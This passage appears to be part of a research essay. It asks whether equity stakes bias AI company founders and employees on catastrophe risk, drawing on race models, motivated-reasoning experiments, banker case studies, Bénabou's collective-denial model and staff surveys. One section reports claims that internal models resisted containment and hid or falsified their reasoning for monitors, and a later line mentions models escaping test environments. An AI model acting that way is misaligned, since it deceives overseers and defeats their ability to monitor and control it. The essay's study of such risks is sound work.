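A developer who thinks it is safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the cost of the catastrophe times the difference in safety. In the example just given, a developer that puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 85% and its rival's at 80% has a premium of 20 × 5%, or 1. That covers the investment, so the developer should deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. This argument applies even to people with no stake, and it gets stronger the more they fear a catastrophe. It is also close to the reasons that several AI companies have given for their own existence. The saviour premium differs from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan treats it as a version of it. Random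 errors are enough to produce the curse, even among people who think equally well of one another. The premium depends on each developer believing that it is safer than the rest, which cannot be true of them all.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical number of competitors, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

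These results depend on treating the rival's behaviour as fixed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let two states choose whether to race or to pause, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. They find that pausing serves a state's own interest once it regards a loss of control as bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. In some cases each state will pause only if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. In others, each will pause whatever it expects the other to do. This is consistent with Tan, who assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will certainly deploy. In the terms used here, Roussel and colleagues allow q to be below 100% and to depend on what the decision-maker does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company that can credibly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors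 to slow down too.

The cancellation also requires that a second developer adds no danger. If each of two systems had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, building both would raise the total risk from 20% to 36%, and the second company would be responsible for the extra 16 percentage points. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor, whether or not participants call it a race. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a weaker excuse than it sounds unless the other developer is almost certain to proceed and would be at least as dangerous. But a person with a great deal of equity can gain from proceeding even when the excuse is weak. In the example, her threshold is already above one half when the rival has a 90% chance of proceeding.

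### Founders decide, employees object

The threshold formula fits someone whose choice determines whether the company proceeds. A founder who runs an AI company is often in or near that position. If delaying a model would cut the share price by 30%, a founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $6 billion on paper by delaying. Unvested equity adds little to this loss because it is such a small part of a founder's holding.

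An ordinary employee's choice is usually whether to object, and her objection will probably change nothing. Suppose she holds $44 million in equity, $20 million of it unvested, and is considering raising an alarm about a model. If she has a 1% chance of causing a delay and a 30% fall in the share price, her expected loss is $132,000. If she also has a 20% chance of losing her job and forfeiting the unvested stock, that adds an expected loss of $4 million, about thirty times as much. Her financial reason to keep quiet therefore comes mostly from the risk of being fired, and it would be just as strong if the share price never moved again.

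The benefit of speaking up shrinks in the same way. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and stopping it would remove that risk. Her 1% chance of stopping it lowers her own risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, the possible loss of $20 million matters about thirteen times as much to her as that reduction, so fear for her own life is far from enough to make her object. With relative risk aversion of 2, the two matter almost equally, and a fairly small concern for other people would be enough to persuade her.

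## Do financial stakes change what people believe about risk?

The threshold formula takes a person's estimate of the risk as given, but a private stake could change the estimate too. Suppose a model has a 12% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the best threshold for society is 10%. A developer who knows the risk is 12% might go ahead because her shares have raised her threshold to 16.7%. Or her threshold might still be 10%, but she might have persuaded herself that the risk is only 9%. She makes the same decision in both cases, and she probably tells the public the same thing.

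Motivated reasoning means sincerely reaching the conclusion one has a reason to want. It calls for different remedies than deliberate recklessness does. Someone who knowingly runs a risk could give an accurate figure confidentially, and a large enough penalty would stop her. But a person who has misjudged the risk would give the wrong figure even confidentially, and she has little reason to fear a penalty for recklessness because she doesn't think she is reckless.

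Motivated reasoning also pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. In the earlier example of five developers with random errors, there was about an 11% chance that at least one would proceed. If their stakes also lowered each developer's risk estimate by an average of five points, that chance would rise to about 58%, even though no developer had become more willing to take a known risk.

It is hard to show that financial stakes have changed what anyone at an AI company believes about risk, because nobody knows the true risk. Researchers have had more success in settings where the right answer eventually becomes known, or where people risk their own money on their beliefs.

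### Taking a side

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave 94 pairs of students the evidence from a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist hit by a car sued the driver for $100,000. One student in each pair took the motorcyclist's side and the other took the driver's. Before negotiating, each student privately wrote down the settlement they thought was fair and a forecast of what a real judge, who had read the same evidence, would award. Students earned a bonus if their forecast was within $5,000 of the judge's figure, so they had a reason to be accurate rather than exaggerate.

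In half the pairs, the students knew their sides before they read the evidence, and the motorcyclists' forecasts averaged $18,555 higher than the drivers'. In the other pairs, the students read the evidence first, and the gap was $6,936. Pairs who knew their sides from the start failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the rest.

The timing suggests that much of the bias arises while people take in the evidence, as they notice and remember whatever helps their side. Someone who first reads about the dangers of AI after accepting a job and a grant of options is like a student who knows her side before reading the case. *Creating Convergence*, by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, found that asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating reduced the bias. The gap in forecasts was $4,674 for these students, compared with $21,783 for those who made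 no list, and 4% of their negotiations failed instead of 35%. The results for students who made no list also replicate the original finding, though largely the same researchers ran both studies.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* with 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

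The difference is modest, and one that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But no money was at stake, and these auditors had good reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form described the study as being about auditor independence and bias.

Moore and his co-authors then ran an experiment that paid participants for accuracy. They put 112 people into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company and each had an agent to advise them. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role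 had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' estimate.

The bias therefore persisted when people were paid for accuracy, as it had in the lawsuit experiment. However, the agents' own financial interest doesn't explain it. Some agents earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for up to $10 of future business from the client. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations, and even agents on the flat fee leaned towards their client. In a further experiment with another 112 people, every agent earned the flat fee and there was still a gap, of $16.5 million to $11.3 million. Moore and colleagues conclude that loyalty to a client affected private beliefs more than money did.

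If that is right, an AI company's employees could still underestimate the danger of its models even if the company took away all their shares. But the experiment is weak evidence that money has no effect. It split 56 agents across six conditions, with only about nine in each, so a moderate effect of pay could easily have gone undetected.

Other experiments do find that financial stakes change people's beliefs. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes one by Mayraz in which participants who stood to gain from a high price forecast higher prices than those who stood to gain from a low one, even though accurate forecasts earned them more. In another, by Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec, people reversed their predictions of an event when their stakes in it changed. The results for self-image are less clear-cut. People gave too little weight to bad news about how their IQ ranked against others', but showed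 no such bias about a rank assigned at random. Perhaps AI researchers are influenced more by wanting to believe that their life's work is good than by money.

### Drug companies and bankers' houses

Stakes in laboratory experiments are tiny, but medicine offers evidence from an industry where they are enormous. In 2012, Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, combined 48 papers to compare industry-funded drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50% of the other studies were positive, about 66% of the industry-funded ones would be. A 2017 update covering 75 papers and more than 8,000 trials reached much the same conclusion, according to *Epistemic Corruption,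 the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

The 2012 review found that industry-funded studies did no worse on the usual checks of quality, such as the risk of bias in their methods. One possible explanation for their favourable findings was that the data didn't justify their conclusions. Companies may also compare a new drug with a weak alternative, leave disappointing results unpublished, or pay for trials of drugs that are likely to work. Some of these practices are deliberate, but funding trials of promising drugs is innocent, so the reviews show that financial interest goes with favourable findings but not what the researchers privately believed. Six of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery did not find this pattern.

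To tell whether people knew about a risk or sincerely believed it was small, one needs to see what they do when their job gives them no reason to pretend. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used public records to examine bankers' purchases and sales of their own homes. The sample was 400 people, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of bundling loans such as mortgages and selling the payments to investors. If these managers had known that a housing crash was likely and close, they would have sold their houses, or at least stopped buying more. The study compared their records with those of 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

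| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitisation managers | Financial analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The managers were buying near the top of the market. Cheng and his co-authors also compared how each person's property trades from 2000 to 2010 turned out with how they would have done by keeping their original homes. On this measure the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. They also did worse than the lawyers, but that difference was small enough to be chance. Managers who sold mortgage securities, the group the public most suspected of knowing the securities were bad, did 6 percentage points worse than those who bought them. The managers' demand for property, relative to the analysts', was also greater in Southern California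 than in New York, even though the bubble was much bigger in Southern California.

Large bonuses could also explain why the managers bought homes. Among those who bought, average income was 37% higher in the boom than before it, compared with a 16% rise for the analysts. But the managers did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes, as they should have if they had expected the boom to end. They might have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against the shares of housebuilders. Cheng and colleagues also admit that the managers were not subprime borrowers themselves, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought about the riskiest loans.

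These results make it unlikely that most of the managers saw the crash coming, but they don't prove that pay was the reason they missed it. Perhaps nobody could have spotted the bubble from the information available, although an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), found that property lawyers did better with their own homes, which suggests that some well-informed outsiders could. Or perhaps people who were already optimistic about housing chose to work in mortgages. The same problem affects any survey that finds AI staff more optimistic than outsiders, since people who expect AI to go well are more likely to join an AI company and keep its shares.

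### Do large shareholdings make executives careful?

A traditional way to discourage recklessness is to make executives own a lot of shares, so that they lose money when the company does badly. Large American banks had done this before 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 of them and found that at the end of 2006, the median chief executive had shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times his total pay for the year.

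Banks whose chief executives had larger financial stakes in them did worse in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake as the dollars the chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Stock options and cash bonuses, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear connection with the banks' performance.

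More than three quarters of the chief executives also reported no share sales in those two years, even as the crisis came, and the researchers found none who had hedged their holdings. The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, about half the shares' value, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the chief executives mistakenly thought the risks they took were good for shareholders.

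Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that the losses are only half the story. They added up what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had received in the years before the collapse:

| In January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
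| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total cash received | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

The head of each bank lost more than $900 million from the peak value of his shares. Yet both management teams came out well ahead over the whole period, while investors who held their shares throughout lost most of their money. Each team had sold more shares in the years before the collapse than it still owned at the end.

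The two studies are compatible. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't foresee the collapse of 2008, since otherwise they would have sold everything. But an executive can knowingly risk a disaster without expecting it to happen. Say a risky strategy lets her take out an extra $20 million every year, with a 5% chance each year of a collapse that would wipe out her remaining $200 million of shares. Her expected loss is $10 million a year, so she gains on average. In any given year she is right to think that the bank will probably survive, so she has little reason to sell. When it does collapse, she loses $200 million and looks as if she had been unaware of the risk. Unsold shares are therefore evidence that an executive didn't expect a crash soon, but not that she thought the strategy was safe. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) examined 14 large financial institutions and mostly sided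 with Bebchuk and his co-authors.

If executives knowingly gambled, the remedy would be to stop them from cashing out before the results were clear, as later rules on bankers' bonuses roughly tried to do. If they misjudged the risks, holding their shares for longer would have made them poorer without making them more careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that the chief executives had stronger incentives than most people to understand the dangers, but that these incentives didn't help.

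The finding may also arise because confident people both keep more of their shares and take more risks. In that case, a large shareholding is partly a sign of optimism. Anthropic's founders each sold only 1.4% of their shares in the offering, which makes them more like the chief executives who kept their shares than like the teams at Bear Stearns and Lehman. That is reassuring about the founders' sincerity but not about their judgment of risk, since the bankers who kept their shares were also sincere.

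### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou goes beyond individual self-deception and models how denial can spread through an organisation, even if its members all see the same facts, infer nothing from one another's behaviour and are under no pressure to conform.

A group of people works on a joint project. They all receive the same news about it, which is good with probability q and bad otherwise. Each then decides whether to go on working, which costs her c. Her eventual payoff is

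θ × [α × (her own work) + (1 − α) × (average work of the others)]

where work is 1 if a person goes on and 0 if she stops. The value of the work, θ, is θH after good news and θL after bad news. The fraction α measures how far her fortunes depend on what she does herself. In a large company it is small, because nearly everything depends on the others.

While people wait for an outcome, they enjoy looking forward to a good payoff and dread a bad one. The strength of the feeling is the expected payoff multiplied by a number s. When bad news comes, a person can accept it or put it out of her mind, perhaps without noticing. Denial makes the wait more pleasant, but it also makes her keep working when she ought to stop.

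In Bénabou's model, a worker whose colleagues deny bad news may become more or less inclined to deny it herself, depending on whether the work still helps others after the bad news (θL above zero) or harms them (θL below zero). If the work still helps, colleagues who ignore the news keep working, which improves her prospects and makes the truth easier to face. If the work does harm, colleagues who ignore the news keep doing damage that she will share, which makes the truth more frightening and gives her more reason to look away. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

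For example, suppose θH is 10, θL is −10, q is 90%, α is 0.2, c is 1 and s is 0.25, with no discounting and no mental effort needed for denial. If the news is bad and an employee denies it, she will lose 1 in wasted work and another 2 from the harm her own work does to her, for a total loss of 3.

If her colleagues accept the news, they stop, and she has nothing to dread. Denial would let her look forward to a payoff of 10, and that hope is worth 2.5 to her. This is less than the cost of 3, so she accepts the news too.

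If her colleagues deny the news, they carry on and she will lose 8 whatever she does. If she accepts this, she feels dread worth −2. If she habitually denies bad news, she knows she would feel confident after any news, so she can't fully trust her confidence and falls back on the original 90% chance that all is well. She then expects a payoff of 8, which gives her hope worth 2. Denial improves her feelings by 4, more than the 3 she loses by it, so she denies the news too.

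| | Colleagues accept the bad news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Her feelings if she accepts it | 0 | −2 |
| Her feelings if she denies it | +2.5 | +2 |
| Gain in feelings from denial | 2.5 | 4 |
| Eventual cost of her denial | 3 | 3 |
| What she does | accepts | denies |

The same person, with the same information and the same stakes, is a realist in one company and a denier in another. In general, for some strengths of feeling, both a realistic group and a deluded group can sustain themselves if

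(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right-hand side is the harm she suffers from other people's denial. In the example, the right-hand side is 8 and the left-hand side is 2.

Larger stakes can also make denial worthwhile. If the payoffs in the example were three times as large, at 30 and −30, and work still cost 1, denial would give her 7.5 in hope at a cost of 7. She would deny the news even if all her colleagues accepted it, so the staff could no longer remain realistic.

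A worse potential disaster could make an employee either more realistic or more prone to denial, because it increases both the harm from her own mistakes and the damage that her deluded colleagues do. The second effect tends to be stronger when her own decisions matter little, so more alarming news could drive a previously realistic staff into denial. In the model, both realism and denial spread from leaders to subordinates, because leaders' decisions affect subordinates far more than the reverse. A founder who takes warnings seriously therefore makes it easier for everyone else to do so.

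Bénabou expects collective denial mostly in enterprises with new and complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and where people can't easily leave or sell. An AI company whose staff hold unvested or locked-up shares seems to fit this description. Forcing executives to keep their shares for longer would help against the gambling that worries Bebchuk and his co-authors, but it might make denial worse because they couldn't sell. People also keep company stock when they are free to sell it, though. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension savings in the company's stock, and most never moved it although they could have at nearly any time.

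Bénabou's model shows how denial could spread, but the evidence that it does is much weaker. He had no formal study of a whole company, only case histories and official reports on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttles. The motive also doesn't have to be money. A safety researcher who owns no shares but expects to die if AI goes wrong also has something to dread, and might deny bad news for the same reason.

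### How far the comparison with AI goes

The experiments paid people a few dollars, while the average Anthropic employee had about $44 million at the offer price. A larger sum gives a person more reason to want a certain answer, but also more reason to find the right one if being wrong would cost her the money. The mortgage managers and bank chiefs had a lot of money at stake and were still wrong, so large stakes don't guarantee good judgment. Nobody has shown how much a fortune on this scale distorts judgment.

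Feedback on the risk of catastrophe is also much slower. The mortgage managers learned from house prices within a few years that they were wrong, and doctors can repeat a drug trial. An AI developer soon learns whether customers like a model, but may learn almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe until one happens. Suppose an observer thinks the risk of disaster per release is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After five releases without a disaster, she should still give the higher figure a 38% chance. A developer who wanted to believe the lower figure could point to five successes, and no one could show that she was wrong. In Bénabou's model, a longer wait also gives hope and dread more weight relative to the eventual outcome.

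The lack of a precedent makes this worse. Moore and his colleagues chose accounting problems without a clear answer because ambiguity leaves room for bias, and a question that nobody has ever seen resolved leaves far more. The experimenters could also pay people for accuracy to test whether they believed their own answers. That isn't possible for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payment if it happened.

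AI leaders differ from the bankers in how likely they say disaster is. Bénabou cites research by Foote and colleagues showing that bank analysts understood fairly well how their mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell, but thought a fall was very unlikely. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has publicly put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%. He is not simply denying the risk, though a financial stake might still have lowered his estimate.

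Motivated reasoning could do more to distort beliefs that attract less attention, such as the chance that a rival will go ahead anyway. In the earlier example, a person with a private stake who persuaded herself that this chance was 90% instead of 50% would more than double her threshold. She could then go ahead without changing her mind about how dangerous AI is.

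## Do people inside AI companies judge the risks differently from people outside?

The largest direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 asked its employees and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who answered expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expect that of their own jobs.

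Park (2026) explains how the two polls worked in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed summary in Korean. Over four days, 1,334 employees from all departments answered the internal poll, about a quarter of the roughly 5,300 staff. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. But the gap with the public would close only if about one in five or fewer of the employees who didn't answer shared the majority's view.

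The 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel. Between 12% and 21% of them answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Including the undecided would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the polling firm repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%. None of this comes close to explaining the gap of about 50 points.

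The survey measured how capable people expect AI to be, not how dangerous they think it is. Someone who expects Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 may have in mind cures, engineered plagues, or both. A more capable system could raise both the world's gain S and the harm H, which might leave society's threshold for proceeding unchanged.

Unemployment is one harm the survey did cover, and employees seem to be gloomier about it than the public. According to DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), an automated news summary, employees expect US unemployment to be above 12% in 2030, while the public expects 8%. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The employees' higher forecast doesn't fit well with the idea that shareholders play down whatever harm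 their product might do. However, AI that replaces a lot of workers also sells well, so a forecast of high unemployment isn't bad news for the share price.

### Who has been right about progress?

Staff who own shares have a financial reason to believe that AI will improve quickly, and company leaders have a reason to tell investors so. One way to check for exaggeration is to compare old forecasts with what happened, as Todd (2026) did for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself.

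Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Todd reckons that their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if given six to 18 months. People with something to sell would be expected to err in this direction. But the leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of people without that incentive, so it would be a mistake to dismiss insiders' views as salesmanship.

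Other forecasters did well on narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with that year's benchmark results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Outsiders can evidently predict next year's test scores quite well, at least if they are interested enough in AI to answer such a survey.

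The leaders' good record also comes from a period of very rapid progress, when anyone who habitually predicted it would have scored well. A mortgage banker who always expected house prices to rise would likewise have had an excellent record in 2005. Even a good record of predicting capabilities is little evidence of good judgment about danger. Company leaders see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, which helps them predict what AI will be able to do but helps much less with predicting whether anyone will be able to control it.

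### How likely do company leaders say a catastrophe is?

Several leaders of AI companies have given substantial estimates of the danger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In October 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Elon Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton on a 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity, although Hinton had far less to gain from AI than Musk did. Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google the year before so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

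In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, many of them academics, who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 5%. Most leaders who have given numbers are therefore more worried than the typical researcher, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply in denial. But these leaders may not be typical. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. Leaders can also gain from sounding worried, because warning that their product might end civilisation makes it seem powerful.

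Amodei is one of the few people who gave an estimate both before and after a huge increase in their wealth. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, the top of the range he had given about two years earlier. Between the two estimates, Anthropic's valuation rose from billions of dollars to $183 billion. If his growing fortune lowered his estimate, something else raised it by at least as much. That is possible, since he had also learned a lot about AI by then, and the two statements did not describe exactly the same outcome. Both statements were also public, and a chief executive's public estimate may differ from his private one.

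Surveys of AI experts in general give a more cheerful picture. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of the experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Many of these experts worked at universities rather than companies. Pew found that 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, while 39% of those at private companies felt the same.

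That difference is in the direction you would expect from self-interest, but it concerns how the companies behave rather than how dangerous the technology is. A person can accept that AI might kill everyone and still think too well of her own employer. This bias alone would matter, because the "saviour premium" requires only that a developer think itself safer than its rivals, however high it puts the overall risk.

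### Alarm among shareholders

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others weren't convinced and thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

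Anthropic's employees still could not sell most of their equity that week, and a halt to training would probably have made it worth much less. If Mills's sources describe their colleagues correctly, people with a large stake in a company can still conclude that its best product is too dangerous to sell, and tell a reporter so.

It is unclear how common the alarm is. Two dozen people are well under 1% of the two companies' combined staff, they were not a random sample, and some may not have been employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

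Employees who are alarmed about the risks can still be biased. An engineer who would have put the risk at 40% if she owned no shares might put it at 20% because she does. She would still be alarmed, and Mills could have quoted her in the same article. Worried employees also don't always favour policies that would make them poorer. Some people in these debates want the companies to keep their best models to themselves and let customers use them only through particular products, which might be quite profitable.

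Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Executives usually own more shares, which fits the idea that bigger stakes lead to lower estimates of risk. But this evidence is the employees' account of what executives believe, and executives also do different work from researchers. Some senior people have worried openly. In September the head of Anthropic's alignment work wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. He was quoting an essay by Amodei about the pace of AI, and it is much easier for an employee to voice a fear in public when the chief executive shares it.

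### The shares that staff kept

In April 2026, Anthropic held a tender offer that gave its staff a chance to act on their beliefs with their own money, as mortgage managers did when they bought houses during the boom. Staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. Financial advisers generally tell people not to keep nearly all their wealth in one company, especially their employer, so the shortfall may suggest that staff had great confidence in Anthropic.

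They may have, but a high expected listing price would be enough to explain why employees kept their shares. Suppose investors offer an employee $60 a share, and she expects to sell at $85 after a listing. If she cares only about the average outcome, she should wait unless she thinks there is more than a 29% chance that the shares will become worthless first. So she could keep her shares even if she were quite pessimistic about the company. Actual prices in the spring funding round and the November offering were close to these.

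Tax is another reason to wait. The federal government takes up to 37% of the gain on shares held for a year or less, and up to 20% after that. A surcharge adds 3.8%, and California takes up to 13.3%. At the top rates, an employee who had recently used cheap options to buy shares would keep about 46 cents of each dollar of gain by selling at once, or about 63 cents by waiting for the lower rate. She would still do better to wait even if the share price fell by a quarter. Anthropic has also matched some employees' donations of shares to charity. Someone who plans to give her shares away has little reason to sell them first, because she would owe tax on the gain and might lose the match.

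Anthropic's tender offer tells us very little about what its staff thought about extinction. Selling shares protects an employee against a government ban, a scandal or a better competitor, but not against an AI system that kills everyone, because cash would then be as useless as shares. If anything, a person who expected the world to end in three years should sell now and spend the money. Few employees seem to have done that, but it would be rash to infer that few were worried.

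### Why the gap does not measure the effect of money

If an accurate survey found that AI company staff thought a catastrophe was half as likely as outsiders did, their shares might be the reason, but people's beliefs also affect where they choose to work. Someone who thinks that building advanced AI is indefensible will rarely apply to Anthropic, and an employee who comes to think so may leave, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. The remaining staff would therefore be less worried than outsiders even if the company paid them entirely in cash.

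Selection can also make insiders more worried. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the most neglected threats to humanity. They joined partly because they were afraid of AI. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov describes choosing between Anthropic and a contract at OpenAI in late 2022. A conversation with a co-founder persuaded him. The co-founder said that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him, and Vendrov doesn't mention money in this part of his account.

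A company's mix of employees changes as it grows, and the resulting shift in opinion could be mistaken for an effect of wealth. Suppose 80% of Anthropic's first 1,000 employees thought the risk of catastrophe was above 10%, and 30% of the next 4,300 thought so. The share of worried employees would then fall from 80% to 39% without anyone changing their mind. Because the share price rose enormously over the same period, an observer might wrongly conclude that wealth had made the staff complacent.

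Insiders also know things that outsiders don't. They have seen the unreleased models that Mills's sources describe, and they use AI far more than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic's staff say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, attributes the gap in expectations to these different experiences, and Park reports that the survey team does too. An easy test would be to survey people outside the company who use AI just as heavily. If they give the same answers as the staff, the gap has little to do with shares.

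Colleagues and leaders influence beliefs too. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which have created a shared set of beliefs. An employee who has listened to these talks for three years probably thinks more like Amodei than when she arrived. She also has more vested equity, so a researcher who compared new and long-serving staff could easily mistake his influence for the effect of money.

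Former employees seem to offer a fairer comparison, because they once had much of the same inside knowledge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". But people who leave over safety were probably more worried to begin with, and many still own shares in their old employer.

### A test that could work

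To find out whether money changes how staff judge the risks, a researcher would need to follow the same people as the value of their equity changed. Suppose two engineers on the same team joined Anthropic eight months apart, and the share price rose so steeply in between that one has $30 million in equity and the other has $3 million. They see the same models and hear the same talks. An outside body could ask each of them in confidence, every few months, how likely a catastrophe is and how much safer their company is than its rivals. If the share price then doubled, one would gain $30 million and the other $3 million, but both would hear the same news about AI. If the richer engineer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe then fell further than the other's, and the same pattern held across hundreds of such pairs, the researcher would have good evidence that money was responsible.

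The researcher should compare changes in the estimates rather than their levels, because the people who joined earlier may always have thought differently. They might also react differently to the same news, so the researcher should check that the two groups' estimates moved together before the price jumped.

A study with about 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3 percentage points, if individual changes in the estimate had a standard deviation of 15 points. Anthropic's August poll drew 1,334 responses, so the company has enough willing staff for a study of this size.

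A lottery would be an even better test of whether financial stakes affect beliefs about the risks. When more employees want to sell in a tender offer than investors can accommodate, the company could draw names to decide who may sell. Chance would then determine whose wealth still depended on the company, so if the winners and losers later differed in their beliefs, it would be hard to explain by anything other than their financial stakes. Anthropic could not have done this in April 2026 because too few employees wanted to sell.

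Even a lottery would show only that money had changed people's estimates, not whether it had made them less accurate. Testing accuracy requires questions that can be answered soon, such as how many times a model will escape its test environment in the next year. Staff who know more should make smaller errors in both directions. If the employees with the most equity kept predicting fewer escapes than occurred, and their colleagues with little equity did not, superior knowledge could not explain the difference.

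## Have financial stakes influenced the decisions of AI company founders?

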